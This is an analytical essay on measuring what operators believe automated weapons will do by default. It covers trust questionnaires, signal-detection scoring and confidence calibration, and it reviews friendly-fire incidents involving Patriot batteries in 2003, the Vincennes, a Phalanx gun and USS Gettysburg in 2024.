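Researchers measure trust far more often than they measure predictions, usually with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its 12 statements express trust, such as that the system is dependable, and the other five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the ratings for the distrust statements and then average all 12 ratings into a single score.

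Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that a single score fitted the answers badly, and they recommend measuring trust and distrust separately. Separate scores make the scale a better measure of attitudes, but none of its statements is about what a system will do next.

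The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) seems closer to what is needed, because four of its nine statements are about understanding. Wojton, Porter and colleagues developed it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They found that answers from both military-affiliated and civilian samples separated into two factors, understanding and performance. But the understanding statements are self-ratings, such as "I understand the system's limitations." An operator who wrongly believes that a battery never fires without an order can agree with all four.

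One of the performance statements is "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds." As the previous section showed, an operator can go through 50 drills without encountering the one state in which the battery fires by itself. That operator could honestly give the statement the highest rating while wrongly believing that the battery never fires by itself.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested TOAST on 294 people recruited online and found that it did not predict reliance either. Participants sorted live bullets from empty casings with help from a simulated system called Helper, which was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Later, they chose whether to hand it groups of four decisions, with penalties for errors that ranged from 1 to 100 points. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how each person's choices changed with the penalty. Its correlation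 with the final TOAST score was −0.03, and with the understanding statements alone it was 0.03. Each person made at most 15 of these choices, so the measure of reliance was noisy and could have hidden a modest relationship, though a strong one is unlikely.

People can also form an opinion of a machine's autonomy without using it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of American soldiers who had crewed armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises. The gunners rated the vehicles' autonomous capability at 2 on average on a seven-point scale, although they had not used the autonomous driving themselves. The researchers suggest that the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators they worked with.

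A newer approach is to ask about trust in a specific situation. Lee (2025) presented pilot results for a measure called responsivity, which uses questions written for a particular machine and task. Scores were higher in the condition designed to raise them, though some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers. Researchers could include a question asking operators to predict the machine's default behaviour, but that prediction would then be the evidence of belief, and the trust score would add little.

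### Reliance, eye movements and surprise

As the Patriot shootdown in the first section showed, operators may leave a battery alone whether they expect it to fire or to wait. Others may realise it is about to fire at a friendly aircraft but run out of time to stop it. All of them would have a reliance rate of 100%, and they might have given identical answers on a trust questionnaire the day before.

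In the first part of Porter and Fealing's experiment, participants accepted Helper's decision by doing nothing, just as an operator accepts a shot in automatic mode. To check that they were still paying attention, the researchers occasionally displayed a biohazard box that participants had to clear by pressing a key. Porter and Fealing point out that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too hard to do alone.

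Agreement with a machine's advice can be just as uninformative. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, asked 90 people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars, first by themselves and then after seeing an AI's verdict. Before seeing the verdict, people who had no information about conditions such as dust storms made the same decision as the AI 60–85% of the time, compared with 80–95% for those who had it. Afterwards, average agreement was about 90% regardless of what information people had received, so the final decisions alone would not have shown the difference in what they understood.

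Interventions reveal somewhat more about an operator's beliefs than inaction, which is compatible with almost any belief. An operator who presses the button to stop a launch probably thought the battery might fire, although some press it as a precaution.

Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the mode indicator. If the operator has not looked at it since the start of the shift, any belief about the mode must come from a colleague, memory or assumption. But an operator can look at the word "automatic" and misunderstand what it means. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, eye tracking captures only perception, the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and is also affected by workload and emotion. In one review it covers, only four of the ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT found a significant correlation.

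Some researchers have recently looked for signals in the brain instead. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested two methods that don't require a freeze. They used electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp, in 29 people, and a technique that tracks blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light in 24 people. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2026), in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals*, had a similar aim. Even a perfect signal of this kind would measure only an operator's level of awareness. A supervisor could use it to detect that an operator had lost track of events, but would still have to ask whether the operator expected the battery to fire or to wait.

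Surprise is better evidence of what an operator believed, especially if the operator says what was surprising, as the MD-88 captain did. But a launch may startle an operator who had no expectation about it, or may do so because the target was unexpected. Surprise also cannot reveal a false belief about a state until that state occurs.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 operators each look at ten paused scenes from a simulation, with the display visible, and predict whether the battery will fire if nobody does anything. It would fire in four of the ten scenes. Together the operators make 200 predictions.

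| | Operator predicts "fire" | Operator predicts "wait" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery would fire | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Battery would wait | 12 | 108 | 120 |

The operators are right 164 times, an accuracy of 82%. But they expect the battery to wait in 24 of the 80 cases (30%) in which it would fire. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the battery waits in most of the scenes. An operator who always answered "wait" would score 60% without predicting any of the shots.

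Signal detection theory separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their tendency to favour one answer when unsure. McClelland (2011) applied it to intelligence analysts' predictions in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, and McGuinness's true-or-false technique also relies on it.

In the theory, each scene gives the operator some impression of how likely the battery is to fire. The impression is usually stronger when the battery would fire, but a few harmless scenes look more threatening than a few dangerous ones. The operator says "fire" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from the two kinds of scene follow separate bell curves with the same spread.

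Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. Both can be calculated from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of firing cases in which operators predicted firing, here 56/80, or 0.70. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of waiting cases in which they predicted firing, here 12/120, or 0.10. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, giving z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.10) = −1.282.

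d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

A d′ of zero would mean that the operators could not tell the two kinds of scene apart. At 1.81, operators who saw one scene of each kind side by side would, about 90% of the time, pick the one in which the battery fires. A c of zero would mean no preference for either answer. Here c is positive, so the operators lean towards "will not fire".

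If the operators had the same sensitivity but no bias, they would miss about 18% of the shots instead of 30%, or roughly 15 instead of 24. They would also raise about 22 false alarms instead of 12, so their accuracy would still be 82%. A test that reported only accuracy could not distinguish the two groups, although the biased group would fail to expect a shot much more often.

Some of the bias is justified. The battery waits in 60% of the scenes, so operators would get the most answers right by leaning slightly towards "wait". With this d′, the best value of c would be ln(120/80) ÷ 1.81, or about 0.22. In combat, the best bias depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and operators near friendly aircraft may do better to lean the other way.

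The pooled figures may not describe any individual. Each operator saw four scenes in which the battery would fire, so the 24 missed shots could come from six operators who got all four wrong, while the other 14 got all four right. Those six would probably hold a false rule and need retraining. Alternatively, all 20 operators could have missed one or two, perhaps in the same scene, which would suggest a problem with the display or the manual. Analysts therefore need to break down the results by operator and by scene before relying on d′. A single operator's d′ is hard to calculate from so few scenes, partly because z is infinite when someone gets everything right. Researchers often avoid this by adding half a case to each cell of the table.

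### Separating ignorance from confident error

An operator who wrongly predicts that the battery will wait may be guessing or certain. A researcher can tell which by asking for a confidence rating with each prediction. The next table shows how confidence in the 132 "wait" predictions from the example might differ between two groups of operators. Each group has 108 right and 24 wrong, so their accuracy, d′ and c are identical.

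| Confidence in "wait" | Group A: right | Group A: wrong | Group A: share right | Group B: right | Group B: wrong | Group B: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 18 | 53% | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Fairly sure | 30 | 5 | 86% | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| Certain | 58 | 1 | 98% | 58 | 18 | 76% |

The operators in group A are mostly aware of what they don't know. They were guessing in 18 of their 24 errors, and were almost always right when they were certain. In a real engagement, their uncertainty would give them some reason to check the mode or ask a colleague. The operators in group B would have little reason to check anything, because they were certain in 18 of their 24 errors. They were also right less often when certain than when guessing.

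Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If operators give percentages, researchers can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability of firing and the outcome, which is 1 if the battery fires and 0 if it waits. If the battery fires, an operator who was 55% sure it would wait gave firing a probability of 0.45 and gets a penalty of 0.30, while one who was 95% sure gets a penalty of 0.90.

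Confidence ratings are useful only with answers that can be checked. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study that used McGuinness's technique alongside a common self-rating of awareness. People who rated their awareness higher tended to be more confident in their answers but less accurate.

### What can go wrong with the answers

A question can teach operators something or remind them of a rule, a concern that critics of SAGAT have also raised. Anyone who hears "Will the battery fire if nobody does anything?" learns that it might. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing in questions on other subjects, withholding the answers until the end, and asking each operator about a given state only once. They can also measure the effect by questioning only half the crews early in an exercise. If the questioned crews later stop more mistaken shots than the others, the questions have probably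 changed what they believed or how closely they watched.

Stopping the exercise to question operators might disrupt the task. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two early studies in which freezes did not intrude on normal behaviour. Later evidence mostly agrees. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT, which freezes the exercise, harmed performance or increased workload, whereas six of 15 found that SPAM, which questions operators as they work, did. So a freeze may be less disruptive than questions asked during the task. But operators' thinking about the system can change even when their performance does not, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats the effect on awareness as an open question.

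Freezing the action to question operators is also impractical in many field exercises. Salmon and colleagues reviewed 17 measures of situation awareness for use in military command settings, where people may be in several places and events don't stop for questions. They judged existing techniques inadequate for such settings and recommended using several together. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses were still calling for common standards for measuring an individual operator's awareness.

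The hardest problem is that operators may not act on the beliefs they state, even when they state them sincerely. During a freeze, an operator has time to work through the rules and may correctly answer that the battery will fire. Twenty seconds later, with an alarm sounding and a commander on the radio, the same operator may fall back on a habit learned in semi-automatic mode and wait to be asked for permission.

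Researchers can test whether a stated belief guides an operator's actions by restarting the simulation straight after asking what the battery will do. Suppose an operator predicts that the battery will fire at a particular aircraft, says that it should not, and has enough time to stop it. If the operator then does nothing, the stated belief was probably not guiding their actions. If the operator had predicted that the battery would wait, that false belief would explain the inaction. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record the prediction, the operator's preference, the time available and the action. Some crews should go through the same scenario without the question, because answering it makes operators less likely to forget what the battery will do.

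## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Nobody had asked the operators beforehand what they expected their batteries to do, so the evidence about their beliefs comes from later inquiries, and much of that work is classified. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the main public account of what the officers in the F/A-18 shootdown intended. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's review of both shootdowns.

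### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and hit the Tornado as it began to descend.

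According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. In the inquiry's description of this arrangement, "autonomous" means that the battery was working alone, not that the computer was choosing targets.

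The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different intervals. The difference matters because ten seconds would have left the crew little time to question what the screen showed before accepting or rejecting it, while a minute would have been enough.

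The Tornado's destruction does not seem to have involved a misunderstanding of the battery's autonomy. The battery fired at the object on the screen, as the crew intended. Their mistake was to accept the computer's classification of that object. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

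An MIT thesis, McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), also supports this reading. McCarthy examined the chain of command, from the two crews to the combined headquarters, for places where people's beliefs about the system did not match reality. He listed two such errors for the Patriot crew, who believed that they were shooting at an anti-radiation missile and that the encrypted IFF code would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. Neither error was a false prediction of what the battery would do once it had classified the object as hostile.

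The closest thing to such an error was on the British side. McCarthy concluded that the Tornado's air wing expected the aircraft to warn its pilots of any IFF fault in flight, which it would not do if the power supply failed. This was a false belief about a machine's default behavior, but it concerned the aircraft's IFF rather than the weapon.

### The F/A-18

Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before any missile was fired.

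On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

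The tactical director, who ran the battalion's part in the air battle from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a hostile missile on their screens, so the first available launcher fired.

There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track on the screen to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battery fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a nearby F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

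Hawley's own accounts differ on this point. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself, which is also what Central Command found. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with the battalion until shortly before the shootdown, offers some support for both versions in *Blue On Blue* (2004). His unnamed sources said that the radar had displayed White's aircraft as a missile, but also that the command centre's screen showed a second, unidentified object. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may be impossible to settle. In both versions the director made the same mistake, giving an order that was meant as preparation but caused a launch.

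The date of the standby practice poses a similar problem. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the practice became standard in some units after "the fratricides", which would mean after both shootdowns. His later version is more plausible, because an order to ready the launchers makes sense only if they were not ready, and Riggs's sources also described an order to bring them up to "operate".

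### What the director believed

Hawley offers two explanations for the order. The director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, which would make the order a mode error. Or the director may have known this but, with a missile apparently on its way, forgotten that readying a launcher would make the launcher fire. A director who had never learned how standby and automatic mode worked together would also have given the same order.

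The director seems to have had in mind launchers that were ready but waiting for a decision, which is how a battery behaves in semi-automatic mode. Under the standby practice, the same words meant something else. The practice was at most 11 days old, so the crews had had little time to learn its consequences, and readying a launcher was harmless whenever there was no hostile track, as with the eight-state battery described earlier.

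The three explanations call for different remedies. A clearer mode display at the command centre might have prevented a mode error. Teaching the rule would help a director who had never learned it, while one who forgot it under pressure would need a warning or a second confirmation before launch.

Alternatively, the director may have wanted to fire. The Washington Post reported that the command centre "ordered that two missiles be launched". If so, the shootdown was a misidentification like the first one, and the battery did what the director expected. However, the Post was paraphrasing Central Command's summary, and the original wording seems to have been less direct. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news story from the time, quotes the summary's statement that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". That is close to Hawley's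 version. But according to the same summary, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to shoot.

Riggs's sources tend to support Hawley's account. They said the order effectively "cocked the gun" and led to an automated launch of two missiles. The crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

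Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, did have time. Its screen showed White's wingman first as an unknown object and then as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman survived. Riggs does not report what mode the battery was in. If it was in automatic mode with its launchers ready, someone must have halted the engagement, because the battery would otherwise have fired while the officers waited. According to Hawley, the director's order was supposed to leave time for this kind of decision.

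Hawley is probably right that the director did not expect an immediate launch. His team read documents from the inquiries, and his account explains why someone who wanted a second look would give an order that left no chance for one. But he does not quote the director, and he published this version 14 years after the event. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues attributed the fratricides simply to misclassified tracks. The F/A-18 shootdown was probably a case of mistaken belief about default behaviour, though the public evidence does not prove it.

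On this reading, the mistaken belief was still only part of the cause. Without the false missile on the screen, the battery would have had nothing to engage. Even if the director had understood what the order would do, the officers might still have looked at the track, believed it and fired.

### The reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. According to Hawley, this was for failing to stop the engagement, not for the earlier order to ready the launchers. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board decided that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify doing so.

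Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. He argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The board could have cited the southern battery, whose officers questioned a similar track and held fire, although they were further from the front and had more time to assess it. According to White's father, White saw two flashes as the missiles launched and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. In that time, a director who thought the launchers were only being prepared would have had to realise they had fired, work out that the target was wrong and get an abort order to the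 battery.

Hawley's objection is convincing if he is right about what the director believed. The board blamed the director for reacting too slowly to a launch, but the more important mistake would then have been not expecting one. The next director would not have learned from a reprimand what readying the launchers does.

Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing the battery to launch status, but did not explain how. Its spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", which suggests that the reprimand may never have been issued.

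### An automatic mode from another system

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Safeguard's rules for controlling engagements. Once someone gave permission, Safeguard's computer largely fought the battle by itself. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify an object.

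Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", or places where an operator could influence the computer's decisions during an engagement. Putting the launchers on standby was a crude one, because it held back every shot and did not let commanders ready a launcher and then consider a particular target. Once a launcher was ready, the computer could engage anything it had classified as a ballistic missile.

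When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot began engaging Iraqi Scud missiles, which moved too fast for operators to control each engagement in semi-automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley believes the apparent success made the Army complacent.

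In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army continued to rely on automatic mode. He recalls that one of the investigators of the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily judge how specific the original warning was. His argument about the system's history does not depend on that warning, since the Army itself had advised against automatic mode in its early guidance.

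### Training, trust and a crew that adds nothing

The Army Research Laboratory began its review in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence. Vane had asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team read inquiry documents, interviewed people at the base and watched crews train. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not try to reconstruct each operator's actions. The review is therefore better evidence about training and design than about what any one person believed.

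The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. Like the designers Bainbridge described, engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those tasks would involve or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews heard little about this. The Army also put inexperienced people in important positions and, after 1991, reduced operator training.

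The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. Rote training can leave operators with false rules. It could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, and also to the uncritical way the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted what the screen showed. Nobody has published the director's training record, so the link to the F/A-18 shootdown is only plausible.

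Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In automatic mode, the crew's main job is to stop the computer's mistaken shots, which requires noticing the error, knowing enough to overrule the machine and acting in time. A crew that cannot do this will let every shot go ahead, as if nobody were there. Hawley thinks the official requirement for "positive human control" has done little to prevent this, because decision-makers often treat having a person at the console as enough to satisfy it.

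The argument fits the Tornado shootdown because the Patriot crew, although they launched the missile themselves, added almost nothing to the computer's judgement. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The launchers were on standby, so the battery would not have fired if the command centre had been empty. People had taken real control of the battery, and then one of them unintentionally gave it up.

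The review's emphasis on excessive trust has the same weakness. Hawley and the laboratory team named "automation misuse", or unwarranted reliance on the machine, as a major cause of both shootdowns. Yet commanders had put the launchers on standby because they did not fully trust the computer. The matching reports probably made the officers more confident about this particular missile, but an order meant only as preparation is not evidence of blind trust.

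Hawley is pessimistic about how much training can help. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such weapons, because humans are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. He still supports automatic operation against a large missile attack, because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to check every target.

### Two fratricides in 11 engagements

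American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were the fratricides, a fratricide rate of 18%. The engagements were not independent, because the crews had similar training and equipment, and the response to the first fratricide helped create the conditions for the second. If they had been independent, each with the same chance of being a fratricide, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate would be about 2% to 52%.

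The 18% rate also depended on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The 18% figure shows how dangerous it was to use a mostly automatic system around so many friendly aircraft, but it does not measure how often Patriot misclassified the objects it detected.

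Two cases are even weaker evidence about causes. One of the two probably involved a mistaken belief about autonomy, so the same kind of interval for the share of Patriot fratricides involving such a belief runs from about 1% to 99%.

The war also provides no clear example of the opposite mistake, in which operators wrongly expect a battery to fire by itself. The Board found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. An operator may still have held this belief without it causing harm.

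### What the other reviews found

The Defense Science Board blamed the fratricides on poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems and a way of operating that was too automatic for the conditions. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its public summary does not discuss the tactical director's order or what the director thought it would do.

The Board recommended solving the third problem by giving operators more involvement and control. This would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, provided that they also had the information and training to question the computer. But the F/A-18 shootdown shows the risk of this remedy, because standby was itself an attempt to give people more control. Each new setting that lets operators stop the weapon also adds a rule they have to learn.

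After the Board published its summary, SpaceNews reported that a spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said it confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true of the F/A-18 launch, since a battery in automatic mode is supposed to fire at an apparent ballistic missile once its launchers are ready. But if the officer giving the order expected the battery to wait, it could work as designed and still fire when the officer did not intend it to. In the same report, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said operators appeared too confident in Patriot's ability to choose targets. That explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better.

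McCarthy's method would suit the F/A-18 shootdown well, because it treats accidents as the result of differences between a controller's model of a process and the process itself. The director seems to have believed that ready launchers would wait for a decision, when in fact they would fire. But McCarthy applied the method only to the Tornado shootdown. His recommendation from that case, that crews learn to classify targets independently of the computer, would not by itself teach them how standby works.

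### What the Army changed

The first change came after the second fratricide, when the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking approval to be practical, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's engagements in 2017.

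The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that operators using it must explicitly consent before the battery engages a track. Like standby, it prevents automatic shots, but without what he called standby's "downside". Of the reforms, it most directly addresses the mistake he attributes to the tactical director, because readying a launcher is no longer enough to let it fire. Operators still need to know whether Weapon Safe is on and what the battery will do if someone turns it off.

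The Army also tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar to a warship's combat information centre. It hoped that a bigger team with more information would make better decisions. The team would also have to decide quickly, and everyone in it would need to know the state of batteries they could not see.

Training changed too. Instructors began using situations like those of 2003, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications and look for evidence against them. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong perhaps the most important change. These lessons mainly address the mistake made by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. An operator could become very good at recognising a misclassified jet without learning which orders will cause a launch, unless the exercises also cover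 that.

The laboratory also tested a different kind of training, based on repeated practice at difficult tasks, with soldiers from a Patriot unit. Hawley reported good results, and units could later buy the extra training equipment. By 2011, however, the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training for individuals or units, and that most changes were additions to old courses. The Army still routinely reassigned operators before they became truly proficient, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

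## Incidents at sea and in recent wars

In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, the tactical director probably expected a Patriot battery to wait when it was about to fire. A similar misunderstanding does not explain two other accidents with highly automated weapons, in which people on American cruisers decided to fire at aircraft that were no threat to them. They were wrong about the aircraft and, in the more recent accident, also about the equipment that should have identified it.

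### What Aegis does by itself

Both cruisers carried Aegis, the combat system that links the radar, computers and missiles of many US Navy warships. Like Patriot, it can find, identify and fire at targets without an order. The crew decides how much Aegis does by switching on "doctrines", sets of rules that each automate one part of the work. The table is adapted from *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that matches these settings with Patriot's.

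| Aegis setting | What the ship does if nobody acts | Nearest Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object but does not label it | Manual identification |
| Identification doctrine | Labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification |
| Auto SM doctrine | Alerts the crew to a threat and waits for them to fire | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at any threat that meets preset conditions | Automatic engagement |

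Other doctrines send IFF queries automatically, or remove tracks from the display that look like clutter, such as weather. A crew can therefore automate identification and still make every decision to fire. An operator may know what the missiles will do if nobody acts, but be wrong about whether the computer is still labelling friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, which had taken off from Bandar Abbas, Iran. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) recounts that it was a scheduled flight to Dubai in an established commercial airway. All of the roughly 290 people on board died.

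The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but according to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Aegis had detected the airliner's civilian IFF code but had also associated a military code with the aircraft. The officer coordinating air defence wrongly accepted the military code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was late and Dubai was in a different time zone. The captain was in a gun battle when he received the report of an approaching F-14, just as one of the ship's guns jammed.

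The evidence for misidentification is strong, because the Aegis system's recordings contradict what the crew reported at the time. But none of this suggests that the crew misjudged what Aegis would do if they did not intervene.

Kahn and colleagues use Vincennes as an example of bias against automation, in which people who have learned to be sceptical of a system fail to use its correct output. However, the Navy's investigating officer concluded that combat stress "may have played a significant role", which could explain why the crew overlooked correct data even if they trusted Aegis.

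The captain may have misunderstood how Aegis assigned track numbers to aircraft. During the engagement, the system changed the airliner's number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Some later analysts have suggested that the captain asked about the old number and heard the other aircraft's altitude. If so, he wrongly assumed that a number would stay with the same aircraft. This would explain why the airliner was reported as descending, but it is a reconstruction, and stress could also explain the report.

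### A Phalanx gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, seems a more likely source of surprises, because in automatic mode it can fire without an order. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett was in an automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy missiles. The gun fired at the chaff and a few rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody. Jarrett's crew may not have expected the gun to fire, or they may have known that it would fire at anything resembling a missile but not realised that chaff could qualify. The familiar account leaves out what the crew expected, so it is not good evidence of a mistaken belief about autonomy.

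### USS Gettysburg, 2024

At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18 that was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew members ejected safely before the missile hit. The ship then fired at another F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

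The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The 152-page investigation also discusses faulty equipment at length, which the summary doesn't mention.

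Gettysburg had several automatic ways to recognise a friendly jet, and at least two were unreliable. One of these was Link 16, a radio network that aircraft and ships use to share their positions and identities. It had been failing for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. that evening.

The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system also failed repeatedly. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), citing the investigation, reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the encrypted mode that identifies friendly military aircraft during the week before the shootdown. There were five more failures and resets in the last five hours. The ship did not report these to the strike group, although standing orders required working IFF.

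These faults were intermittent. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe several kinds, including out-of-date IFF information on the display and encrypted replies that did not appear. Such faults are probably harder to notice than a complete failure, because the display still identifies some friendly aircraft correctly.

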